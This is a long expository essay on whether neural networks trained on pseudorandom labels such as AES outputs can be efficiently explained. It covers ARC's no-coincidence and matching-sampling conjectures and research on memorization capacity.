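# Training Neural Networks on Pseudorandom Data: Can the Result Be Explained?

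## The question, and what pseudorandom functions, hashes and ciphers are

Pseudorandom data looks like a record of coin flips but comes from a short program. A neural network, the kind of adjustable program behind most current AI, can learn to reproduce a stretch of such data. It is an open question whether anyone could describe, with reasonable effort, what inside the network produces the right answers.

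Suppose a network has 300,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and is trained on a million different 128-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. After training, it gives the right label for every string. If its answers were unrelated to the labels, the probability of this would be 2^−1,000,000, the same as that of a million fair coins all landing heads, so something in the weights accounts for the success.

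Now suppose someone made the labels by encrypting each input with AES, the most widely used cipher, under a secret key and keeping the first bit of each result. A program of a few kilobytes and a 16-byte key are enough to produce every label, while the labels take up 125 kilobytes and the weights, at 32 bits each, take up 1.2 megabytes. Yet nobody who has only the inputs and the labels can find the rule, or even tell that there is one. What would an explanation of the weights look like in that case?

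### Fitting and generalizing

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights determine how the network maps inputs to outputs.

*Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis* (Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to train a neural network. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the known labels. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training often runs for hundreds of epochs.

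This loop minimizes only the loss on the training examples. A network fits the data if it gets those examples right, and it generalizes if it also gets new inputs from the same source right. A network can fit random labels but can't generalize from them, because the training labels carry no information about the label of a new input. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports experiments in which networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels still differed substantially on inputs they had not seen. Perfect fitting therefore doesn't determine what a network does on other inputs, and an explanation of its weights has to cover that too. Networks trained on labels from AES should also fail to generalize, since a feasible training run that predicted new labels better than chance would be an attack on the cipher.

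### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers define pseudorandomness through a game. A pseudorandom generator G is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. A tester D receives an n-bit string, which is either an output of G or n real coin flips, and answers 1 or 0. What matters is whether D answers differently in the two cases. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the tester's advantage as

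advantage of D = |Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

where s is a random seed and u is a string of n random bits. A tester that always answers 1 has advantage zero, and so does a tester that ignores its input and flips a coin. The generator is secure if every feasible tester has negligible advantage. "Feasible" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/k^c for every constant c, however large. The definition also allows the tester some advice prepared beforehand for each seed length, so a precomputed table of modest size does not help it either.

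An equivalent definition, which Finzi and colleagues credit to Andrew Yao, is that no feasible program can read the string so far and guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. This version is closer to machine learning, because a trained network is also a feasible program making predictions.

The definition depends on the limit on computing time, because a tester with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every one. For the AES labels, this means trying up to 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, which would take a machine that checked a billion billion keys per second around ten trillion years. The chance that any key reproduces a million truly random labels is at most 2^128 × 2^−1,000,000, or 2^−999,872. So the million AES labels almost certainly determine the key, although nobody can recover it from them.

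A generator produces one long string, while a pseudorandom function is a family of functions from which a secret key picks one. The tester is given either a function from the family, picked by a random key, or a truly random function, without being told which. A truly random function gives a fresh random answer to every new input and the same answer when an input is repeated. The tester chooses inputs, using earlier answers to choose later ones if it likes, and then gives its verdict. The family is secure if, again, no feasible tester has more than negligible advantage. This is a demanding requirement, because there are 2^(2^128) functions from 128 bits to a single bit and 128-bit keys can pick out at most 2^128 of them, yet no feasible tester may be able to detect that almost all the possible functions are missing.

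### Ciphers and hashes

A block cipher is the standard practical candidate for such a family. In the notation of Bellini and colleagues, it takes a block of b bits and a key of κ bits. Each key selects one permutation of the blocks, so different blocks always map to different blocks and the holder of the key can decrypt. The cipher gets its strength from applying a fairly simple "round" many times, each time mixing in a round key derived from the main key. AES-128 uses 128-bit blocks, a 128-bit key and ten rounds. After two rounds, each output bit depends on only 32 of the 128 input bits. In the full cipher, each output bit should look like a randomly chosen function of all 128 input bits.

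(There is a small catch. A permutation never gives the same output for two inputs, while a random function sometimes does, so a tester could wait for a repeat. With 128-bit blocks that takes on the order of 2^64 questions. Among a million random outputs the chance of even one repeat is about 1.5 × 10^−27, so for the network with a million labels the difference does not matter.)

A cipher can also be used as a generator. A randomly chosen key serves as the seed, and the output is the encryptions of 1, 2, 3 and so on, joined end to end. With AES, encrypting the numbers up to a million turns a 128-bit key into 128 million pseudorandom bits. Anyone who could tell those bits from coin flips would have broken the cipher. Finzi and colleagues point out that JAX, a programming library for machine learning, generates random numbers this way, though with a different cipher.

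A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, list the properties it needs. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, a second input with the same output as a given input, or any two inputs with the same output. A hash is not a pseudorandom function on its own because it has no key, so a tester who knows which hash is in use can compute it and compare. Standard constructions solve this by feeding a secret key into the hash along with the input. Domunco and colleagues also turned toy versions of Keccak, the family behind the SHA-3 hash standard, into networks using a compiler, a program that translates a function into a network without any training. Weights that compute a hash therefore exist, at least at toy scale,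 but that is no reason to think gradient descent would find them.

The security of all these constructions is a conjecture that rests on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Experiments with neural networks support the conjecture. In *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026), networks acted as the tester against three public-key encryption methods, ML-KEM, HQC and RSA-OAEP, and scored close to 50%, the level of random guessing. They succeeded when an encryption scheme reused a counter value that it should have changed every time. The survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that networks find no exploitable signal in properly used AES and have partial success only against weakened ciphers.

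### Where the question comes from

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, wants explanations of networks to be usable by an algorithm, whether or not a person could read them. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, argued in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) that it might be possible to learn such explanations in parallel with the network.

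The argument assumes that someone has a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks candidates. Finding an explanation is then a search, as training is a search for weights. Suppose the explanation needs no more parameters than the model. If training were an exhaustive search through all settings of the weights, an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer, because the space to search would be no larger. If training were a local search, which tries small random changes and keeps the helpful ones, the same condition would have to hold at each step, so that a small change to the model never required a bigger change to the explanation. Real training uses gradient descent, which is harder to analyze. Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would carry over to gradient descent, but he did not derive this.

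Christiano also gave up the simple version of the claim in the same essay, because very simple rules can produce patterns whose explanation is longer than the rules. He revised it to include the computation needed to run the model, conjecturing that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He reported that he had neither a clear counterexample nor a strong argument for the worst case.

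In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he took over as the center's executive director, Christiano restated the conjecture as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely, and it is close to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", the starting point of ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it was, which he gives less than even odds.

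Pseudorandom labels look like they could make him lose the riskier bet. Fitting a million labels is computationally feasible. Their shortest description is the cipher with its key, and finding the key would take ten trillion years. If explaining the weights required finding the key, explaining them would take far more computing than training them, and the conjecture would be false.

The weak point is the "if", because gradient descent could not find the key either. Training uses only feasible computation, and the weights it produces may hold nothing more than a stored table of answers, which would have an explanation that doesn't involve a cipher.

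It helps to separate two questions. The first is whether training on such data leaves structure in the network's weights that has no efficient explanation. Roughly, an efficient explanation is a description no longer than the network that lets an algorithm predict the network's behavior with no more computation than testing it would take. The second question is whether the cipher and its key explain the weights. They give a compact account of the million labels, but they don't specify what the network does on the rest of its 2^128 possible inputs, where another network that fits the same labels may well behave differently.

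ARC's writing supports both answers to the question about the source. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, Christiano writes that for a function f sampled at random, there is no shorter explanation of the labels than the brute fact that y = f(x). He also says there that a purely computational system should have a complete explanation. Anyone with the key can see that AES computed the labels, but to anyone else they look like the output of a random function.

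*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of ARC's agenda, discusses a similar case, the game-playing network AlphaZero, which learned without any human data. In principle, a short program and a random seed determine everything about AlphaZero. The essay suggests that a useful explanation might also need a longer program that runs faster, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. On that view, naming the source of the pseudorandom data would be only part of an explanation.

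### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an attempt to explain the weights of a network trained on a secure pseudorandom function. The closest published experiments only measure accuracy.

Bellini and colleagues trained small networks on random functions of seven bits, which have only 128 possible inputs. When the function depended on one of the seven bits, about 13 training examples were enough for perfect accuracy on the held-out inputs. When it depended on six, about 113 were needed. When it depended on all seven, the networks never reached perfect accuracy, however many examples they were given. Bellini and colleagues also used about 17 million examples to train a network to predict one output bit of a miniature AES cut down to two rounds. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on new inputs, but after two rounds that bit depends on only 12 of the 48 input bits, so this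 reduced cipher is far from a secure function.

In *Mage*, Erickson (2025) trained a network on a real cryptographic problem, predicting elliptic-curve private keys, byte by byte, from the matching public keys. Computing a public key from a private one is easy, but there is no known feasible way to recover the private key on an ordinary computer. A network with 784 million parameters fitted 100,000 pairs with 99% accuracy in 14 epochs. On held-out pairs it got 0.42% of the bytes right, compared with 0.39% for blind guessing. Erickson then trained on an endless supply of fresh pairs, so that there was nothing to memorize, and after 35 million of them the loss had not changed. Erickson also speculates about breaking keys with memorized tables, which these results do not support. The experiment is still a very clean demonstration of fitting without generalizing, but how the network's parameters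 store the 100,000 keys remains unexplained.

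## What would count as an efficient explanation

Judging whether weights like those of Erickson's network could have an explanation requires a standard for what an explanation must do. ARC has proposed several, which grew out of Gowers's idea about coincidences.

### Outrageous coincidences

Gowers asked why mathematicians are often confident of unproved statements, such as that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion instead of 10%, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason. The reason can be an informal argument rather than a proof, as long as it makes the fact unsurprising.

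ARC turned the principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every logic gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole computation can run backward. A circuit C that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits, if they are deep enough, are pseudorandom permutations, so ARC estimates the odds by treating C as a truly random one. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^−n chance of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

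(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The probability that none does is around 10^−455,000.

Some circuits have property P anyway. A circuit that flips every bit has it, because the zeros at the end become ones, and in that case the reason is plain from the gates. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that accounts for it, and that someone could write the structure down. Formally, there should be a fast (polynomial-time) verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

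- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If the 99% were 100%, V would have to certify property P exactly, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists and ARC's researchers think this is false. With 99%, V only has to recognize structure that could produce the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V should accept all such circuits, including those without the property, since it may have no way to tell them apart.

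ARC chose property P partly so that V couldn't rely on testing instead of an explanation. In an earlier version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. V could have run the circuit on a few random inputs and accepted if every output was 1, without any explanation. Testing is useless for property P, because even among the inputs that end in n zeros, only about one in 2^n would show that a random circuit lacks the property.

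Some readers of the proposal think it is false. One pointed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the quickest way to learn what many simple systems do is to run them. Most truths about such systems would then have no explanation beyond "we checked". The same reader cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that any given formal system has some theorems whose proofs are extremely long in that system but short in a stronger one. ARC answered that a heuristic argument can count as a reason and that V does not check proofs. The reader replied that any system of heuristic arguments would have similar gaps.

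Jacob Hilton of ARC gave a better answer, based on counting. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to happen 1% of the time. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten of them should happen by chance. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to occur by chance anywhere in the set of possibilities. Property P meets this condition once n is large enough. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each, and by a rough count this allows at most about 2^231,000 different circuits when n = 20. The probability of property P is about 2^−1,500,000, so chance alone should not produce even one circuit that has it.

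This deals with arbitrary facts, such as a cellular automaton that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, but it doesn't show that every circuit with property P has a *short* explanation. ARC examined small circuits with the property and found their structure obvious, but this is weak evidence about large ones.

The conjecture will also be hard to settle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a response to ARC's proposal, derives a stronger version in which the fraction of circuits that V wrongly accepts can be made as small as one likes. The derivation needs an extra assumption about how problems in NP reduce to one another, and V may become exponentially slower as the permitted fraction shrinks. Its author leans toward thinking the conjecture is false, but points out that a disproof would also prove P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard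 axioms of mathematics can't prove it. ARC also says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

### The same conjecture for neural networks

A commenter on ARC's post sketched a version for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A computable process generates random text with much less entropy, or real unpredictability, than uniformly random text of the same length. The surprising property is that a transformer gets a low average loss when it predicts this text. There should be a deterministic, polynomial-time verifier that accepts every transformer with the property when given a suitable π of polynomial length. For 99% of all transformers, no π should make it accept. The commenter noted that the verifier can't simply test the transformer on a few texts, because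 a transformer with low average loss can still do badly on any particular few.

A pseudorandom generator would qualify as the source because its output contains no more entropy than its seed. But as with the AES labels, no feasible training could achieve a low loss on output from fresh seeds, and a network that had memorized one stretch of output would fail on the next. So the sketch applies to networks that generalize, which excludes the network that fits a million AES labels.

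Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. Suppose two different inputs go into a very wide random network, and k is the correlation between the values they produce at one layer. The correlation at the next layer is then a fixed function of k, which depends only on the activation function σ (the nonlinear function inside each unit). If k = 0, the next correlation is

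(mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²)

where both means are over a standard normal input. For ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this comes to 1/π, or about 0.32. Two inputs with unrelated values at one layer therefore have related values at the next, and further layers push the correlation toward 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function with mean zero, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson proved, using an approximation for wide networks, that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean zero. A ReLU shifted down by about 0.4 qualifies as well.

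Whether a behavior is surprising therefore depends on the architecture. Deep ReLU networks with random weights commonly give nearly the same output for every input, but deep tanh networks with random weights are very unlikely to do so.

Dunbar and Aaronson stated a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and said they were agnostic about whether it is true. Their surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n coordinates are all negative. As stated, this property isn't rare. Each input has a 2^−n chance of an all-negative output, so on average one input gives such an output, and the chance that none does is about 37%, as with the half-scrambled circuit above. V would have to accept that 37% of networks, which contradicts the 99% condition. Restricting the property to the first half of the output coordinates would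 repair this, because the chance would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

### Matching random sampling

In these conjectures, an explanation only has to persuade a verifier that an apparent coincidence is not due to chance. ARC now uses a stricter standard, under which an algorithm given the explanation should be able to predict the network's average behavior at least as well as someone who runs the network on random inputs.

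ARC's *Competing with sampling* contains the full statement, the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture and θ its weights, so that M_θ is a particular network. It takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, both strings of bits, and outputs a number. ARC's claim is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

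- G runs in time proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network;
- averaged over random contexts c, the squared error of G's estimate of the mean of M_θ(c, x) over x is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x;
- G is "mechanistic".

The time limit and the error bound both come from sampling. Averaging the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs takes that much time and has that much expected squared error. For the network with 300,000 weights and ε = 0.01, the explanation may take up some fixed multiple of 1.2 megabytes, and G may use about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 0 and 1 about equally often, the variance is 1/4, so G's typical error can be at most half a percentage point.

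ARC added the context because π could otherwise just state the answer. With a context, π has to be fixed before anyone knows which question will come up. One could treat the first 64 bits of a 128-bit input as the context, for example, and ask how often the network outputs 1 on inputs that begin that way. There are 2^64 such questions, far more than π has room to answer one by one. (Hardly any of them touches a training example, since a million training inputs have at most a million different beginnings. To ask about the fit itself, one has to let x range over the training examples and let M compare the network's answers with the labels.)

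"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The working rule in ARC's 2026 account of its agenda is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The essay illustrates this with a function λ that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. λ is simple to define, but its values look like coin flips. Suppose we want to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2^30 by checking m of them. A sampler adds up the m values and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator with no other information adds up the same values and divides by 2^30, which amounts to guessing zero for every unchecked number. If that guess is badly off, ARC expects some argument to explain why, and that argument belongs in π.

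ARC illustrates what belongs in an explanation mainly with a circuit that has 100 input bits and one output bit. A naive analysis of the gates suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If the 2^100 outputs were independent fair coin flips, their average would almost never differ from one half by more than about 10^−15, so a gap of one percentage point needs an explanation.

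Suppose only the first 10 input bits affect the output. Then there are just 1,024 cases, and the circuit outputs 1 in about 502 of them. In 1,024 coin flips one expects 512 heads, give or take 16, so 502 is unremarkable. In ARC's view, π should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, which has no explanation. G computes that number by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases.

The example also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G has time for just 512 runs, it can check half the cases and count the rest as fifty-fifty. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a modest improvement. No explanation helps with the unchecked cases. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which should have more structure to use.

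Pseudorandom functions seem to be part of what G has to count. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* mentions a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash and advises treating its output as random.

### Explanations one can find

The matching sampling principle guarantees only that an explanation exists. To use the explanation, someone has to find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. E may take no more than a constant multiple of T's running time. The error bound is the same, but it holds on average over seeds as well as contexts. A π that meets the conditions of the original principle is an efficient explanation. It is also findable if an E within this time limit can produce it.

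The seed includes the random starting weights and the random choices of training data, so E can replay the whole training run. ARC imagines E working alongside T, adding to π whenever a training step adds structure to the weights. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. ARC does not require G to be able to check π.

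One reason to give E so much access comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning a way to scramble a program so that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its input-output behavior. Someone could in principle scramble a network's weights this way, and then nobody could recover the structure from the weights alone. ARC plans to record the structure as it forms during training.

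For labels made with AES, it matters a lot where the key is. If T draws the key from its seed and computes the labels itself, E gets the key too. If someone else made the labels and kept the key, E has only the labels, and no feasible E can work out the key. The formal statement doesn't clearly separate these cases, because it allows a different E for every T. If the labels are a fixed part of T, some E has the key written into it. A fair test would have to draw the key at random and keep it out of the seed.

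### Counting the surprise

Surprise accounting is ARC's way to compare explanations that are only partly successful. It measures surprise in bits, where an event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, and uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation gets longer, in bits, with every detail it must specify that could have been otherwise. The added bits are offset if the behavior is more likely given those details.

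ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. The two halves of the circuit read the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
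| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate saves almost 150 bits, while describing it takes only one. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely saves as many bits as it takes to describe, until one also notices the pattern of AND and OR gates. Together, the two patterns mean that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

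The method can also help decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Hilton, who wrote the example, filled in one half of the circuit at random and built the other half as its negation, so there was nothing more to find.

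ARC applies this to networks that memorize facts. A lookup table is a poor explanation if another explanation, perhaps based on how the network generalizes, has a lower total. If none does, the table is good enough. For a network that gets a million random-looking labels right, the total with no explanation is 1,000,000 bits.

### Compressing the weights

The form π should take is still open, but ARC's best guess is a kind of compression. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to the original's length and then run it. ARC hopes that if weights have enough structure to make an estimator inaccurate, the same structure allows a shorter description of them. Researchers would then look for an estimator that works on incompressible weights without an explanation, and use the compressed weights as the explanation in all other cases.

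The time limit excludes many short descriptions. A program that contains AES, a key, the training code and a seed could rebuild the network with 300,000 weights exactly, but only by repeating the training. A hundred epochs on a million examples take roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the number of weights. If someone had instead filled in the weights directly from AES output, a program with the key could rebuild them within the limit, so a compression would exist even though nobody could find it by studying the weights.

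ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) concedes that the idea doesn't quite work as stated, because compressing a network's weights could miss the relevant structure. The network might first compute a one-way function of its weights and then use only the result, in which case the relevant structure would be in that result.

ARC's 2026 account also draws on "sophistication", which refines the idea that a string is complex if no short program produces it. By that definition a random string is as complex as possible, even though the only thing worth knowing about it is that it's random. Sophistication counts only the length of the program needed to describe a set in which the string is a typical member. For a network, the explanation would describe a distribution over weights, and the actual weights would look like a random draw from it. An estimator that handles random draws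 could then work from that distribution.

### What ARC can do so far

ARC's successes are with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain layered networks whose weights are independent normal random numbers. Their algorithm never runs the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means of the units' values, their covariances and, if there is time, correlations among three or more units. For a network of width n and fixed depth, they proved that this can reach the same accuracy as sampling in about 1/n of the time, provided the required error is small enough. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions.)

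In tests on ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the algorithm estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

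ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports similar methods for several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of a random logical formula. These methods roughly match sampling, except on one problem about random matrices, where they do worse. None of them uses an explanation, because random instances have no structure for π to describe.

Trained weights are much harder to handle than random ones. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. They conjecture that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure, but only if they are also given the training trajectory, or whatever other process selected the weights. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks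 with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last layer of weights is trained. For these networks, π is a set of tables that summarize the function the network computes, and the remaining difficulty is calculating the average from them quickly enough.

ARC compares its whole research program to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and a training step as the inductive step. In 2026 ARC opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve the base case, and noted in the announcement that even tiny trained networks are a challenge. According to the 2026 account of the agenda, ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem in which structure has to be identified and passed to an estimator. The account calls continued failure to find one that it does understand "a huge red flag".

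## Networks that memorize truly random labels

In the simplest case, a coin toss decides the label of each of the million strings. There is then no cipher or key to find, so anything that remains hard to explain must lie in the network itself.

### Fitting coin flips

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on random labels in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and did not change the training procedure. A network with 1.65 million weights got every training label right but classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the real labels with the same settings, it classified 85.75% of new images correctly.

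Random labels slowed training by only a small factor. In another test, Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each photograph in a different way. The networks fitted these images too, and began to converge sooner than with random labels, perhaps because scrambled images lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network got 95.2% of a million random labels right.

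Zhang and colleagues also showed how to build a network by hand that fits any labels. For n inputs of d numbers each, it needs 2n + d weights, or 2,000,128 weights for a million 128-bit strings. The first d weights project every input onto a line. Each of the n hidden units switches on just before one input along the line, and its output weight corrects the network's output to match that input's label. Such a network is easy to explain, because anyone can follow the line and read off the labels in order.

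At the time, researchers were trying to explain why networks generalize at all. A standard answer had been that a network too limited to fit noise must learn real patterns, but these networks could fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical study, also concludes that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not choose from a simple class of functions. Anyone trying to explain a network's weights therefore cannot treat a perfect fit as evidence of a rule behind the labels.

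*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that image networks trained on random labels also learn properties of the images themselves. In its experiments, networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The first round sometimes helped the second because of these learned properties, but it sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialized.

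### How many bits a weight holds

A network that can fit any list of a million binary labels needs a different setting of its weights for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible lists. At 32 bits per weight, this requires at least 31,250 weights, and gradient descent needs many more.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of transformers by training them on random text. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. It therefore carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, a standard compression method can use the model to encode it in log2(1/p) bits. The saving is what the model has stored:

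memorized bits = 704 − log2(1/p)

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps each. As they added sequences to the training data, the number of bits memorized rose and then leveled off at a capacity roughly proportional to the number of weights. Their headline figure is 3.6 bits per weight, with averages of 3.51 for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights. Individual models range from 2.86 to 4.23. These figures are lower bounds on what the models could hold, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

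At 3.6 bits per weight, a million bits need about 280,000 weights, so 300,000 should be just enough. Morris and colleagues tested a model of nearly this size, with 335,000 weights, which stored 1.14 million bits at 16-bit precision and 1.34 million at 32-bit. Doubling the precision increased the average capacity across their models by only 9%, so most of the bits in a 32-bit weight store nothing about the data.

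Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million weights and got 3.95 bits per weight. After a sixteenth of the training steps, the figure was 3.04. As a check, they scored random sequences that their models had never seen and measured less than a quarter of a bit of memorization out of 704.

These experiments stored long sequences, whereas the network with 300,000 weights must store only one bit per input. Two other studies come closer to that task, and both found much lower capacities. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, gave small transformers one random label per input, out of 115 possible labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 sequences of 100 coin flips.

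| Study | Data stored | Bits per weight | Weights needed for a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of 64 random tokens | 3.51 to 3.83 | 261,000 to 285,000 |
| Tan and colleagues | Sequences of 64 random tokens | 3.95 | 253,000 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | 0.785 | 1.3 million |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Sequences of 100 coin flips | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 million |

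The training methods differed as well as the data. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorizing, and Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized once the model got 90% of its bits right. So 300,000 weights is an optimistic estimate for memorizing a million one-bit labels, and a real experiment might need a million weights or more. A larger network would make the list of labels even shorter relative to the weights.

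Song and Ye also found that memorizing takes much longer as the labels use more of a network's capacity. The number of epochs was about 12 × e^(11.1f), where f is the fraction of capacity used. By this formula, a network needs about 37 epochs to fill a tenth of its capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. Under ARC's rules, slower training also allows more time to find an explanation.

### Where the labels are

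In a transformer, attention layers carry information between positions in a sequence, and MLPs (plain layered networks) process each position separately. To find out which of the two stores random sequences, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences with new ones halfway through training. The network forgot the old sequences but learned the new ones much faster than it had learned the first set. When they restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights, the network recalled the old sequences better than chance, so the MLP weights must hold information about particular sequences.

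The attention weights had learned a reusable way to identify which sequence the network is processing. Many attention heads read from fixed positions, whatever the sequence. Using this mechanism, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, could memorize some new sequences after seeing them once. Training on coin flips had therefore produced a mechanism that isn't specific to any one sequence, and a full explanation of the weights would have to include it.

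Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to memorize random facts about 4,096 subjects, each with 2 to 16 relations such as "birthplace". Every subject had its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. When training could adjust the embeddings, the network stored the answers in them. Each embedding became roughly a sum of vectors for that subject's answers, and the MLP picked out the answer for the relation being asked about. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the MLP and computed embeddings for a new set of random facts. The network answered many questions about the new facts without retraining.

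The network with 300,000 weights can't store its labels this way. Its inputs are strings of bits with no embedding of their own, so the labels have to sit in weights that all the inputs share. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, worked out what a lookup table in shared weights can look like. They proved that an MLP with one hidden layer satisfies

MLP(z) = average over i of y_i × K(x_i, z)

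where the x_i are stored inputs, y_i is the MLP's output on x_i, and K measures how similarly the hidden units respond to x_i and z. (The stored inputs have to be varied enough for K to be well defined.) The output for any input z is then a sum of table entries, weighted by similarity.

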